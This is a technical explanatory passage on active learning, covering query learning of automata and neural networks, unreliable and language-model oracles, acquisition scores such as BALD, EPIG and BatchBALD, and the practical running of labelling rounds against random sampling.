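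This compromise works well when the oracle is a piece of equipment, because equipment answers any sequence of inputs, however odd, and gives the same answer each time if someone can reset it. In an account by Fritz Vaandrager that D'Souza reproduces, researchers learned models of bank cards from several European countries. Each card took between 855 and 1,696 queries, including test queries, and the resulting models had four to eight states. At Philips, engineers learned models of an old software component and its replacement, then compared them automatically. Some of the discrepancies were faults in the old component.

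### A blur between a 5 and a 7

Membership queries can help with neural networks too. In *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, Baum and Lang (1990) rebuilt networks with a single layer of hidden units from the networks' answers to queries. Each hidden unit outputs 1 if a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a threshold, so it divides the input space along a flat surface. Finding a set of such surfaces that fits given examples is NP-hard even for two hidden units.

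Their method locates the surfaces one at a time, starting with one positive and one negative example. Because the network classifies them differently, the line between them must cross at least one hidden unit's surface. A binary search along this line finds the crossing point. If the network has $n$ inputs, the learner finds $n$ points on the same surface in a similar way and solves $n$ equations for the unit's weights. It then starts again with another pair of examples.

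Baum and Lang tested this on randomly generated networks. For target networks with 100 inputs and 50 hidden units, or 200 inputs and 30 hidden units, backpropagation (the usual training method, which adjusts all the weights together) fitted only 90% of the training data after 150 hours of computing. The query method reached 99% accuracy in an hour and a half. With 200 inputs and 200 hidden units, it found at least 197 of the surfaces in each of five trials and classified at least 98% of new inputs correctly. On two interleaved spirals, a standard puzzle of the time, it made 15 to 45 errors on 576 test points, compared with 80 to 125 for backpropagation.

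The query learner had an advantage because it could ask for labels that backpropagation never saw. The more important condition was that the oracle was a network or a formula, so it could label any point exactly. Baum and Lang concluded that methods like theirs were essential to the future of neural networks. The field instead got very far with backpropagation and more data.

Lang and Baum then tried the method on handwritten digits, with people answering the queries. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) report in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* that a typical query was a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and that people answered very inconsistently. Freund and colleagues add that many of the images contained no recognisable character.

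The midpoint of two images is the average of their pixels, like a double exposure. Bisection moves the queries towards the point where the label changes, which is where people are least sure, so the better it works, the worse their answers become. The effort is also mostly wasted, because a digit reader doesn't need to classify blended images that never appear on envelopes.

### Staying close to real data, or asking about a whole region

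The simplest remedy is to ask only about real inputs, as Freund and colleagues do with a form of selective sampling. Selective sampling and pool-based sampling have largely replaced constructed queries wherever people supply the labels.

A compromise is to make queries by slightly changing real examples. Suppose a filter marks an email as spam if it mentions a prize and contains a link, or if it asks for a password and has an attachment. Given a spam email that clearly meets only the first condition, the learner can change one feature at a time and ask for the new label. Removing the greeting has no effect, but removing the link changes the label, which shows that the link is part of the rule. *Distribution Free Learning with Local Queries* proves that queries that change a single feature of a real example are enough to learn rules of this form efficiently, if each condition has a reasonable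 chance of producing such clear examples. Without queries, the problem is at least as hard as learning decision trees, for which nobody has found an efficient method.

For automata, however, the same paper shows that small changes don't help in general, even if they alter $n^{0.99}$ of a string's $n$ symbols. For example, an automaton might take input in which every symbol is repeated many times to guard against errors. A string with a few changes then either means the same as before or is obviously damaged, so the learner could have predicted the answer. $L^*$ is powerful because it can ask about strings that may look nothing like the ones that occur naturally.

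A learner can also keep the real inputs and ask a different question about them. In *Active Learning with Simple Questions* (Kontonis, Ma and Tzamos, 2024), the learner describes a region and asks whether every example in it has a given label. If an unknown line separates the positive points in a plane from the negative ones, two crossing lines can divide the points into four regions with about a quarter of them in each. The unknown line can't pass through all four regions, so at least one contains only positives or only negatives. The learner can find that region, and so label a quarter of the points, with at most eight yes-or-no questions. Repeating this on the remaining points takes about 200 questions for 1,000 points and about 400 for a million. With ordinary label queries, a learner may in the worst case have to ask about every point.

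Region queries also shorten the search for a rare class. To find a positive interval of length 0.01 between 0 and 1, a learner can ask whether everything below 0.5 is negative, then keep halving whichever part contains a positive point. This takes about seven questions, compared with a hundred probes of single points.

This counts each region query as one question, however much work the answer takes. Kontonis and colleagues argue that checking a region can be much easier than labelling everything in it, which is true if the oracle knows a general fact about the region or can run one test on a pooled sample. But a radiologist asked to confirm that 500 scans are all healthy still has to look at each one. Kontonis and colleagues also prove that, for some hypothesis classes, a learner restricted to simple regions needs far more questions than one allowed to describe complicated regions.

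### Oracles that err, abstain or charge

Exact learning can fail badly when an oracle makes even one mistake. In the run with an even number of *a*'s, suppose the oracle wrongly says that the machine accepts *ab* but answers the other four questions correctly. The learner then concludes that *b* leads from "odd" to "even", and its automaton misclassifies about 49.9% of all strings of length ten, which is no better than random guessing.

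Asking the same question repeatedly reduces errors that vary at random. If each answer is wrong 10% of the time, independently, the majority of five answers is wrong less than 1% of the time. Repetition doesn't help with persistent errors, where the oracle gives the same wrong answer every time. Angluin and colleagues study the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the errors but can lie about only a limited set of strings. They prove that a learner can still identify automata efficiently if the answers to equivalence queries are correct. This is possible because a few exceptions don't make an automaton much more complicated. For example, an automaton that accepts strings with an even number of *a*'s needs two states, and one that also accepts *ab* needs five. The learner can therefore learn the rule together with its exceptions, then use true counterexamples to find which answers were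 false.

It's often better for an oracle to abstain than to guess. For the digit problem, Angluin and colleagues propose letting people answer "I don't know" when, for example, they can't tell whether a blur is a 5 or a 7. The final rule may then label those inputs either way.

Stan and colleagues apply a similar idea to proving that software is safe. In one example, two tokens start at opposite ends of a track and move in opposite directions at the same time. The learner looks for a set of positions that includes every starting position, excludes every collision, and has no legal move leading out of it. Finding such a set proves that the tokens never collide. Many different sets would work, so the oracle can only sensibly answer "don't know" about some positions. It can still give partial information, such as "if the set contains this position, it must also contain that one". Their algorithm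 collects these facts as logical constraints and uses a solver to propose a set that satisfies all of them.

People may also abstain because they haven't decided what the category means. Huang, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany*, describe someone who is sorting web pages into "basketball" and "other" and comes across a page selling basketball jerseys. At first the person can't decide, but after several such pages settles on a policy and applies it from then on. Huang and colleagues model this by giving each new page of the undecided kind a probability $\beta$ of prompting the decision. The wait adds at most

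$$\frac{3}{\beta}\ln\frac{4}{\delta}$$

queries to their bound, which also includes the cost of learning from the pages the person can already label. For $\beta = 0.1$ and 95% confidence, the extra term is about 130, although the average wait is only ten undecided pages. Skipping every page that a person hesitates over would therefore be a mistake, since seeing more of them is what leads to a decision.

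Finally, oracles differ in price. In 2008, Pinar Donmez and Jaime Carbonell proposed "proactive learning", in which the learner chooses both the example and the oracle, weighing the value of an answer against its cost and the chance that it is wrong. Suppose an expert charges $10 and is right 99% of the time, while a novice charges $1 and is right 80% of the time. If novices make mistakes independently, the majority answer of five is right 94% of the time and costs $5. But if the same confusing feature misleads all of them, paying for more novices doesn't help.

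### Language models as question writers and as oracles

Language models have made constructed queries practical again, at least for text. A model can write a product review or customer complaint that a person can read and label, which Baum's method couldn't do for digits. *From Selection to Generation* (Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) surveys this work. In some systems, a model writes new examples and people label them. In others, the model supplies both the example and the label, and a filter discards any pairs that fall below an accuracy threshold. A model can also write or label the first training set, which avoids the slow start active learners have with rare classes.

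However, generated text can be readable without being typical. A generated angry complaint may be better spelled and more to the point than what customers write, and a classifier trained on such complaints would learn about the wrong inputs. Duan and colleagues' ultrasound system avoids this problem because specialists label only real scans.

Language models are cheap oracles and don't suffer from fatigue. Xia and colleagues report that labelling text in low-resource languages with GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model from OpenAI, cost much less than the estimated price of human labels. *L\*LM* (2024) uses a language model to answer an automaton learner's membership queries, which are questions about whether a given string is a positive example. The system restricts the model's final answer to "yes", "no" or "unsure" and stores each answer to avoid repeating a question. This keeps the oracle consistent,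 but any errors also persist.

A learner trained on a model's labels will learn the model's mistakes. Let $\eta$ be the fraction of inputs the model labels incorrectly, and let $\varepsilon$ be the fraction on which the learner disagrees with the model. For two-class labels, the learner's true error is then between $|\eta - \varepsilon|$ and $\eta + \varepsilon$. If the model is wrong on 8% of inputs and the learner disagrees with it on 1%, the learner is wrong on between 7% and 9%. Training on more labels from the same model brings the learner's error closer to 8% rather than to zero.

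Active selection can increase the share of wrong labels when a model does the labelling. Suppose a model mislabels 5% of all inputs but 30% of borderline ones. A learner that queries only borderline inputs would get a training set with 30% of its labels wrong, compared with 5% for a random sample. Using several models may not help much, because models trained on similar text can share misconceptions. Xia and colleagues note that language models inherit biases from their training data, and that their answers to psychological tasks often resemble those of people from Western, educated and industrialised societies. Human annotators have biases too, but a varied group may at least disagree with one another.

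These errors are easy to miss. If the same model labels the test set, the learner in the earlier example will appear to have 1% error instead of about 8%. People should therefore label a random test sample, even if a model labels everything else. With 400 correct labels, an estimated error rate of 8% would be accurate to within about 2.7 percentage points. Many systems also send difficult cases to people and leave the rest to the model. This saves money, but the system has to identify the difficult cases. Letting the model answer "unsure" helps, but it won't catch the cases in which the model is confidently wrong.

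### Copying a model through its interface

Anyone who can send inputs to a proprietary model and read its outputs has a membership oracle, whether or not the owner intends it. In a study included in D'Souza's material, researchers built a Lego robot to press the keys of a smartcard reader for internet banking, and learned a four-state model of the reader that revealed a security flaw. Baum and Lang's experiments also, in effect, copied a network from its outputs. Large modern models have far too many weights to recover this way, so a copier would usually train another model to give similar answers on the inputs that matter. Constructed queries suit this purpose well because the original model will respond to almost any input. A successful copy will also reproduce the original's errors. The owner can make copying harder by raising prices, limiting the number of queries, returning less detail,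 or refusing or falsifying some answers, but most of these measures also make the service worse for ordinary customers.

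## Scoring candidate queries

Ideally, a learner would rank candidates by how much their labels would improve its later predictions. It can't calculate this without the labels, so every acquisition function is a substitute. Those that need the least computation measure the current model's uncertainty about a candidate. Others estimate how far the label would narrow down the possible models, or how much error would remain after retraining. Some spread the queries over the data without using the model's predictions. All the scores described here are for learning a whole function, because finding the best design requires different ones.

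### Scores from one model's probabilities

Suppose a classifier gives each label $y$ a probability $P(y \mid x)$, and $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_2$ are its first and second choices for $x$. Settles lists three common measures of uncertainty:

$$\text{least confidence: } 1 - P(\hat y_1 \mid x)$$

$$\text{margin: } P(\hat y_1 \mid x) - P(\hat y_2 \mid x)$$

$$\text{entropy: } -\sum_y P(y \mid x) \log_2 P(y \mid x)$$

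Least confidence is the model's estimate of the chance that its best guess is wrong. The margin is the difference in probability between the two most likely labels, and the learner queries the candidate with the smallest margin. Entropy measures, in bits, how evenly the probability is spread over all the labels. It is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when the probability is split evenly between two labels.

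With two labels, all three measures pick the candidate whose probability is closest to one half. With more labels they can disagree, as in this example of three chest scans that a model must grade as normal, moderate or severe.

| Scan | Probabilities | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49, 0.48, 0.03 | 0.51 | **0.01** | 1.16 |
| 2 | 0.46, 0.40, 0.14 | **0.54** | 0.06 | 1.44 |
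| 3 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | **1.50** |

Each measure picks a different scan (in bold). Settles suggests entropy when the probabilities need to be accurate, and margin or least confidence when the aim is fewer wrong guesses. He also reports that experiments comparing the three have given mixed results.

These scores need only one prediction per candidate, so a learner can apply them to a very large pool. One weakness is that they pick outliers. A badly corrupted scan may have probabilities near one half but resemble nothing else in the pool, so its label says little about other scans. A common remedy is to multiply the uncertainty $a(x)$ by the candidate's average similarity to the $U$ inputs in the pool:

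$$a(x) \left( \frac{1}{U} \sum_{u=1}^{U} \mathrm{sim}(x, x_u) \right)^{\beta}$$

The exponent $\beta$ sets how much similarity counts. With $\beta = 1$, an outlier with uncertainty 1.0 and average similarity 0.1 scores 0.10, while a more typical scan with uncertainty 0.7 and similarity 0.4 scores 0.28.

A second weakness, which is harder to fix, is that a single model's probabilities don't show why a label is uncertain. A probability of one half may mean that the model has seen too few similar examples, or that both labels really are equally likely.

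### Disagreement among several models

Query by committee uses several models that all fit the current labels reasonably well. The learner can get them by training on different random resamples of the data, for example, and Settles reports that committees of two or three often work well. If $V(y)$ of the $C$ members vote for label $y$, the simplest measure of disagreement is vote entropy:

$$-\sum_y \frac{V(y)}{C} \log_2 \frac{V(y)}{C}$$

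Counting votes discards each member's confidence. If two committee members give a candidate a 0.51 probability of being positive and two give it 0.49, their votes split evenly, just as they would with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. The vote entropy is 1 bit in both cases, although the members hardly disagree in the first.

Expected information gain keeps the confidence. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, define it as the expected drop in the learner's uncertainty about the model's parameters, $\theta$, when the label arrives:

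$$H[\theta \mid D] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\, H[\theta \mid y, x, D]$$

Here $H$ is entropy and $D$ is the labelled data. Calculating this directly means updating the model for every candidate and every possible label. But information is symmetric, so the label reveals as much about the parameters as the parameters reveal about the label. The same quantity therefore equals

$$H[y \mid x, D] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\, H[y \mid x, \theta],$$

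which needs no extra updates. The first term is the entropy of the models' average prediction, and the second is the average entropy of their separate predictions. Houlsby and colleagues call this score BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement.

Suppose four equally plausible models each give the probability that a scan is abnormal, for three candidates:

| Candidate | The four probabilities | Entropy of the average | Average of the entropies | Information gain |
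|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| B | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |
| C | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 0 bits |

A and B have the same entropy, because the average prediction is 0.5 for both. But the label of A would reveal nothing about which model is right, since all four gave it the same probability. If B is abnormal, the probability of each of the first two models rises from 0.25 to 0.475, and that of each of the other two falls to 0.025. The uncertainty about which model is right drops from 2 bits to 1.29, which is the gain of 0.71 bits in the table.

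Information gain measures reducible, or epistemic, uncertainty, which is the doubt that more data would remove. Irreducible, or aleatoric, uncertainty would remain even if the learner knew the right model. All of the doubt about A is irreducible, as is all of the doubt about C, where every model gives such a scan a one-in-ten chance of being normal. But uncertainty is irreducible only relative to the inputs the model receives. A sharper scan or a blood test might settle the diagnosis for A, even though another thousand scans of the same kind would not.

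The split also depends on how good the set of models is. Four untrained networks that all output 0.5 for everything would give every candidate an information gain of zero, wrongly implying that no query would teach them anything. If all four models share the same mistake about C, a learner using this score will never query C.

Houlsby and colleagues tested the distinction on artificial data with a block of randomly labelled points on the boundary between two classes. Selecting queries by entropy or by counting a committee's votes worked badly because both methods kept querying the noisy block. Selecting queries by information gain avoided the block. On many of the real datasets, entropy worked just as well, which suggests that those labels contained little noise. Information gain sometimes worked poorly for the first few queries, when the model could overfit, so Houlsby and colleagues suggest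 choosing those queries at random.

### Information that doesn't improve the predictions that matter

Users usually care about a model's predictions, not its parameters, and learning about the parameters may not improve the predictions. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a Gaussian process, a model that assigns probabilities to smooth curves. The learner has to predict a curve at inputs between 0 and 1 but measures it at $M, 2M, \dots, M^2$. Each distant measurement provides about half a bit of information about the curve. With $M = 1{,}000$, the learner gains about 500 bits but still knows essentially nothing about the curve between 0 and 1.

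Large, messy pools cause the same problem, because they contain more unusual inputs on which the models' predictions differ. In a test with two-dimensional inputs, Bickford Smith and colleagues found that BALD's accuracy fell as the pool grew. With 100,000 candidates it did much worse than random selection, because it kept querying points at the extremes.

Expected error reduction addresses this directly. For each candidate and each label it might have, the learner retrains the model and estimates how many mistakes the new model would make on the pool $U$. It then averages over the possible labels and picks the candidate with the smallest total:

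$$x^* = \arg\min_x \sum_y P(y \mid x) \sum_{u \in U} \left( 1 - \max_{y'} P_{+(x,y)}(y' \mid u) \right),$$

where $P_{+(x,y)}$ denotes the model retrained with $(x, y)$ added. With 10,000 candidates and ten labels, one query takes 100,000 retrainings and a billion predictions. Users can reduce this by sampling the pool or approximating the retraining, but it remains expensive. It can also mislead, because the learner estimates future mistakes from the model's own confidence. A label that would make the model more confident but no more accurate therefore looks like an improvement.

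Expected predictive information gain, or EPIG, pursues the same goal without retraining. It measures how much the candidate's label $y$ would reveal about the label $y_*$ of a random target input $x_*$:

$$\mathrm{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x_* \sim p_*}\, I(y; y_* \mid x, x_*).$$

The distribution $p_*$ describes the inputs on which the model will have to make predictions. $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one label reduces uncertainty about the other. For classification, Bickford Smith and colleagues show that maximising EPIG is equivalent to minimising the expected error after the query, when error is measured by log loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes.

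To see the difference from BALD, suppose that hospital archives contain some dog scans, including candidate B. Another scan, D, is of a human, and models 1 and 3 give it 0.95 while models 2 and 4 give it 0.05. The target scans are all human, and the four models split on them in the same way as on D.

The information gain is 0.71 bits for both B and D. If D is abnormal, models 1 and 3 become much more likely, and the probability that a target scan is abnormal rises from 0.5 to 0.905. EPIG gives D a score of about 0.55 bits. If B is abnormal, models 1 and 2 become more likely, but one gives a probability of 0.95 that the target is abnormal and the other gives 0.05. The probability therefore stays at 0.5, and EPIG gives B a score of 0.

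Calculating EPIG from $K$ models and $M$ sampled targets takes on the order of $MK$ operations per candidate, compared with $K$ for BALD. Bickford Smith and colleagues compared the two on three versions of a handwritten-digit task. EPIG did better on all three, and its advantage was by far the largest when the learner had to tell 1s from 7s but the pool contained all ten digits. It kept most of its advantage when the learner used random inputs from the pool as targets.

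The choice of targets can also help with rare classes. In another version of the test, five digits each made up 1/55 of the pool and the other five each made up 10/55, but all ten were equally common in the final task. If the learner knows the class proportions in the final task, it can sample target inputs from the pool with weights that correct for the imbalance. An input that the model is certain belongs to a rare digit gets a weight of $(1/10)/(1/55) = 5.5$, and one it is certain belongs to a common digit gets 0.55. This still depends on the model recognising some members of the rare class, and if the targets omit a group of inputs, the scores give little weight to learning about that group.

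*Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces EPIG to a 1992 proposal by David MacKay called mean marginal information gain. *Causal-EPIG* (2025) adapts EPIG to estimate how much a treatment would change the outcome for different people.

### When the answer is a number

In regression, the learner predicts a number, and its expected squared error has three parts. One is noise in the measurements. Another is bias, which arises when no model in the class can fit the true function. The third is variance, the extent to which the model's predictions depend on which data it happened to receive. For a fixed model class, choosing queries mainly reduces the variance. The variance-reduction method introduced by Cohn, Ghahramani and Jordan picks

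$$x^* = \arg\min_x \mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[ \sigma^2_{+x}(x') \right],$$

where $\sigma^2_{+x}(x')$ is the estimated variance of the prediction at $x'$ after adding a measurement at $x$. For many models, the learner can estimate this without retraining. The usual calculation inverts a matrix with a row for each parameter, so the cost grows with the cube of the number of parameters.

Suppose the learner fits a straight line and has four measurements to make between −1 and 1. The variance of the estimated slope is inversely proportional to the sum of the measurements' squared distances from their average position. This sum is 4 if the learner takes two measurements at each end and about 2.2 if it spaces them evenly, so even spacing gives 1.8 times the variance. But if the true relationship is a curve, the learner can't detect this from measurements at the ends alone. Choosing measurements to minimize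 variance assumes that the model class is right and ignores bias.

Gaussian processes avoid the restriction to straight lines and make EPIG cheap to compute. If the measurement noise has the same known variance everywhere, the reduction in uncertainty doesn't depend on the answer, so the learner has no need to average over possible answers. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the candidate's value and the target's under the current model, the information is

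$$I(y; y_*) = -\tfrac{1}{2} \log_2 (1 - \rho^2).$$

A correlation of 0.9 gives about 1.2 bits, and a correlation of 0.1 gives less than 0.01. The correlations depend on hyperparameters, such as how quickly the curve can bend, and the learner usually has to estimate these from the same data. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) points out that EPIG ignores what a query would reveal about the hyperparameters. If the model assumes too smooth a curve, it will be overconfident in the gaps between measurements, and EPIG will leave them unexplored.

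### Covering the data

A learner can avoid relying on uncertainty estimates by choosing queries that cover the pool evenly. Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, call this core-set selection. If $s^0$ is the set of labelled points, the learner picks a set $s^1$ of at most $b$ more that minimises the largest distance from any point to its nearest labelled one:

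$$\min_{|s^1| \le b}\ \max_i\ \min_{j \in s^0 \cup s^1} \Delta(x_i, x_j).$$

The distance $\Delta$ compares the features that a neural network computes just before its final output, so images with similar content are close together. Finding the best set is computationally hard, but repeatedly adding the point farthest from its nearest chosen point gives a distance at most twice the smallest possible.

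Sener and Savarese prove an upper bound on the gap between the average loss on the labelled points and the average loss on the whole pool. The bound is the sum of a term proportional to this covering distance and a term that shrinks as the pool grows. A label lowers this bound only if it reduces the distance. The proof assumes that nearby inputs have similar label probabilities and that the network fits its training labels perfectly. It uses a different loss function from the one in their experiments.

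Coverage takes little compute, because the learner computes each point's features once and then only compares distances. However, the farthest point is often an outlier. If the only labelled point is at 0 and the unlabelled ones are at 1, 2, 3 and 10, the learner queries 10 first. Coverage also queries points in regions where the model already predicts well, and it depends on meaningful features. *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds* (Ash, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports tests in which core-set selection often did worse than random selection on complex data when the network wasn't designed for images.

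### Choosing a batch

Learners that train large networks usually request labels in batches. According to Sener and Savarese, this is because a single label barely changes such a network and each round requires a full training run. Batches also suit specialists, who would rather grade fifty scans in one session than wait for a new request after each one.

Selecting the ten highest-scoring candidates often yields near-duplicates, because an acquisition function gives similar inputs similar scores. If one scan scores highest, other scans of the same patient probably score almost as high. Each would be informative on its own, but after the first is labeled, the rest add little.

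Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, score the batch as a whole by the information that all its labels together would provide about the parameters:

$$I(y_1, \dots, y_b; \theta \mid x_1, \dots, x_b, D).$$

In the four-model example, B and a near-copy of B score 0.71 bits each, so adding their scores gives 1.43. Together they provide only 0.88 bits, because the copy tests the same distinction again. B and D provide the full 1.43 bits, because B separates models 1 and 2 from models 3 and 4, while D separates models 1 and 3 from models 2 and 4.

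Checking every possible batch would take far too long, so BatchBALD starts with the best single candidate and keeps adding whichever one increases the joint score most. This procedure always reaches at least 63% ($1 - 1/e$) of the best possible score. Calculating the joint score exactly still requires considering every combination of labels, and ten images with ten possible labels each have ten billion combinations. Kirsch and colleagues typically calculated the score exactly for the first four images and then estimated it from 10,000 sampled combinations.

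The BatchBALD paper tested the method on a digit dataset with three slightly noisy copies of every image. Choosing the ten images with the highest BALD scores did worse than random selection, while BatchBALD still performed well. On the ordinary dataset, BatchBALD needed a median of 90 labels to reach 90% accuracy, compared with 120 for BALD. Choosing images in batches of ten with BatchBALD worked almost as well as choosing them one at a time.

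For larger batches, *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov, 2023) proposes an approximation to the joint score that takes less compute. However, *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information* (2022) identifies one approximation to information gain that just adds up separate scores, so the batch can contain duplicates again.

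Ash and colleagues' BADGE (batch active learning by diverse gradient embeddings) works with batches of thousands of examples. It uses gradients, which show how training on an example would change the network's weights.

1. For each unlabelled input, treat the network's best guess $\hat y$ as the true label.
2. Calculate the gradient for the network's last layer. The part for label $i$ is $(p_i - \mathbb{1}[\hat y = i])\, z(x)$, where $p_i$ is the predicted probability, $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $z(x)$ is the vector of features.
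3. Choose a first input, then add others at random, with probability proportional to the squared distance between an input's gradient and the nearest gradient already in the batch.
4. Request the labels, retrain and repeat.

With two labels, a prediction of 0.5 gives a gradient about 0.71 times as long as the feature vector, and a prediction of 0.9 gives one only 0.14 times as long. Gradients for uncertain predictions therefore tend to lie far from the others, while those for confident predictions cluster near zero, and their inputs are rarely chosen for the batch. Near-duplicates have almost the same gradient, so once one is in the batch, the others have almost no chance of being chosen. Using the model's best guess in place of the true label is cautious, because any other label would give a gradient at least as long.

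In experiments by Ash and colleagues, diversity-based methods often did better in early rounds and uncertainty-based methods did better later. BADGE generally matched the better method at each stage, without any adjustment by the user. However, it uses only one network's probabilities. If candidates A and B both have a predicted probability of 0.5 and feature vectors of equal length, their gradients are equally long, so BADGE doesn't screen out labels that are pure noise.

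### Where the uncertainty estimates come from

BALD and EPIG need a set of plausible models, and training dozens of large networks takes a lot of computation. A common shortcut is Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units during training, and leaving it on for predictions gives a slightly different network each time. Kirsch and colleagues used between 10 and 100 of these variants and say that the approximation adds significant noise. Using few variants also limits the score, because ten equally likely models can yield at most $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, of information, however large the batch.

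BatchBALD uses dropout to make several variants of one network, and each variant must keep the same units off for every candidate. Otherwise, the learner can't determine whether two candidates divide the variants in the same way. A random forest doesn't need dropout, because each of its decision trees can serve as one model.

With some pretrained models, the learner can test the effect of a new label without retraining. A tabular foundation model, for example, takes labelled rows of a table as input and predicts the label of another row without changing its weights. *When, Where, How* (2026) calculates EPIG by adding the candidate row to the input with each possible label and measuring how the predictions for the target rows change. The score is zero exactly when no possible label would change them. With 1,000 candidates and three labels, this requires predictions from 3,000 modified tables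 instead of 3,000 training runs. The scores are still only as reliable as the pretrained model's probabilities.

Language models can produce long answers, so users often estimate uncertainty by sampling. Xia and colleagues describe a method that generates several answers to the same question and measures how much they vary. If seven of ten answers agree and the other three agree on a different one, the entropy is 0.88 bits. Entropy doesn't distinguish an ambiguous question from one the model lacks the knowledge to answer. If the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the estimated uncertainty is zero. Other systems ask a language model to rank the candidates by usefulness, which gives the user no formula to check.

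Scoring candidates by a language model's internal signals takes less computation, but it has worked badly. Osman, Merrett and Middleton (2026), in *Activation-Based Active Learning for In-Context Learning*, tried to choose worked examples for a model's prompt. They calculated simple statistics of the model's internal activations, such as their average and maximum, and compared these with the model's accuracy when given each example. The rank correlation never exceeded 0.33 in either direction, where 1 would be perfect. The models were small, with at most eight billion parameters, and each prompt contained only one example. Osman and colleagues recommend using the model's uncertainty or its attention weights instead, but they didn't test either.

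### Matching a method to the problem

The table compares the scores with one another, not with random selection, which is sometimes hard to outperform. It also treats every query as equally expensive, which is rarely true in a laboratory.

| Situation | Method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Few labels so far | Random or core-set queries first, then an uncertainty score | A model trained on a handful of labels gives unreliable probabilities. Coverage doesn't use them, although it does need good features, for example from a pretrained network. |
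| Noisy labels | BALD or EPIG | Both give a score of zero to inputs whose labels all the models regard as coin flips. Entropy and vote entropy lead the learner back to them. |
| Large batches | BatchBALD for about ten queries, BADGE for hundreds or thousands | Both avoid near-duplicates, but BatchBALD's joint score becomes expensive as the batch grows. |
| Rare class | EPIG with reweighted targets, starting from a few known members | The weights direct queries towards the rare class, but only once the model can recognise some of its members. |
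| Regression | Variance reduction, or EPIG with a Gaussian process | Both target error across the inputs that matter, often without retraining. A few spread-out queries at the start help to estimate how quickly the curve bends. |

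## Running the labelling rounds and comparing them with random sampling

A labelling campaign involves several decisions besides which acquisition function to use, and a poor decision on any of them can cancel the gain from choosing queries well. Suppose a hospital has 50,000 unlabelled chest X-rays, about 5% of them abnormal, and enough money for 2,000 labels. The hospital has to decide how many scans to label before the model starts choosing, how many to send to the radiologists at a time, how to retrain the model, when to stop, and how to measure the result.

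### The seed set

It is hard to choose queries with an untrained model, which practitioners call the cold-start problem. They usually get around it by first labelling a random sample, the seed set. If the seed set is too small, it may leave out whole classes. A seed set of 20 scans has a 36% chance of containing nothing abnormal. With 100 scans the chance is below 1%, but a condition that appears in one scan in 200 is still missing 61% of the time. The model then assigns that condition to whichever class it most resembles, often with high confidence, so ranking scans by uncertainty won't bring those scans to a radiologist.

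If you plot accuracy against the number of labels, a poor start appears as a learning curve that runs below the one for random selection in the early rounds. Most real campaigns have no random curve to compare with, so a more practical warning sign is that a class known to exist hasn't appeared after several batches.

Some published experiments start from an easier position than the hospital's. *Parting with Illusions about Deep Active Learning* (Mittal, Tatarchenko and colleagues, 2019) starts with a random sample containing equal numbers of every class. That makes little difference on its image datasets, where the classes are equally common anyway. To build such a sample with 50 abnormal scans, the hospital would have to label about 1,000 scans chosen at random, which is half its budget.

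Seed sets can also be too large. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tried seed sets from 5% to 50% of the pool. When half the pool is already labelled, even a perfect acquisition function can save at most the labels for the other half.

### Batches and retraining

After a seed set of 100, the hospital has 1,900 labels left. It would retrain the model 38 times if it labelled in batches of 50, but only four times in batches of 475. With small batches, the model can use more recent labels when it chooses what to label next, but if a training run takes all night, 38 of them take more than a month.

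The wait between batches may bother people less than researchers expected. Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, surveyed 144 people who work on language processing. More than half of those who answered a question about waiting would accept a one-day wait. In the projects respondents described, the wait ranged from under a minute to a week.

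When a batch is too large, its later labels mostly repeat information from the earlier ones. One way to check is to label half of a batch, retrain the model, and score the other half again. If most of those scans no longer rank near the top, smaller batches would save labels. Methods that score a whole batch jointly reduce the repetition, but their scores still come from a model that hasn't been trained on any of the batch's labels.

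Retraining can go wrong unnoticed. Settings that suit 100 labels may not suit 2,000, and tuning them requires a separate validation set, whose labels should be included in the total label count. If the model selected the scans in that set, the tuning favours borderline cases over ordinary ones. Neural networks also vary somewhat with the random start used in training, so accuracy can fall between rounds even when the training set has grown.

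Small design choices can also affect the results. In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) at first got results that differed widely from those of an earlier paper with a very similar set-up. Much of the difference came from using different pretrained word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model.

### Deciding when to stop

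Romberg and colleagues collected details of 33 projects since 2020 in which people supplied the labels. In 39% of them the loop ended when the budget ran out, and in 30% after a check on a held-out set of trusted labels. Another 12% stopped after a fixed number of rounds or labels, and 3% relied on a person's judgement. Only 12% used an algorithmic stopping rule.

A rule of that kind might end the loop when the model's predictions on the pool stop changing, or when no remaining candidate has a high uncertainty score. It needs no extra labels, but it relies on the model's confidence. If the model is confidently wrong about a whole group of scans, the loop will end too early.

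Measuring accuracy on a held-out set avoids this problem, but the measurement is noisy. If the model is right on 90% of 500 scans, the 95% margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points, while a batch of 50 labels might raise accuracy by half a point. Comparing two rounds on the same scans is less noisy, but half a point is still only two or three scans. A rule that stops after two rounds without improvement will often stop by chance, so it's safer to look at the trend over many rounds.

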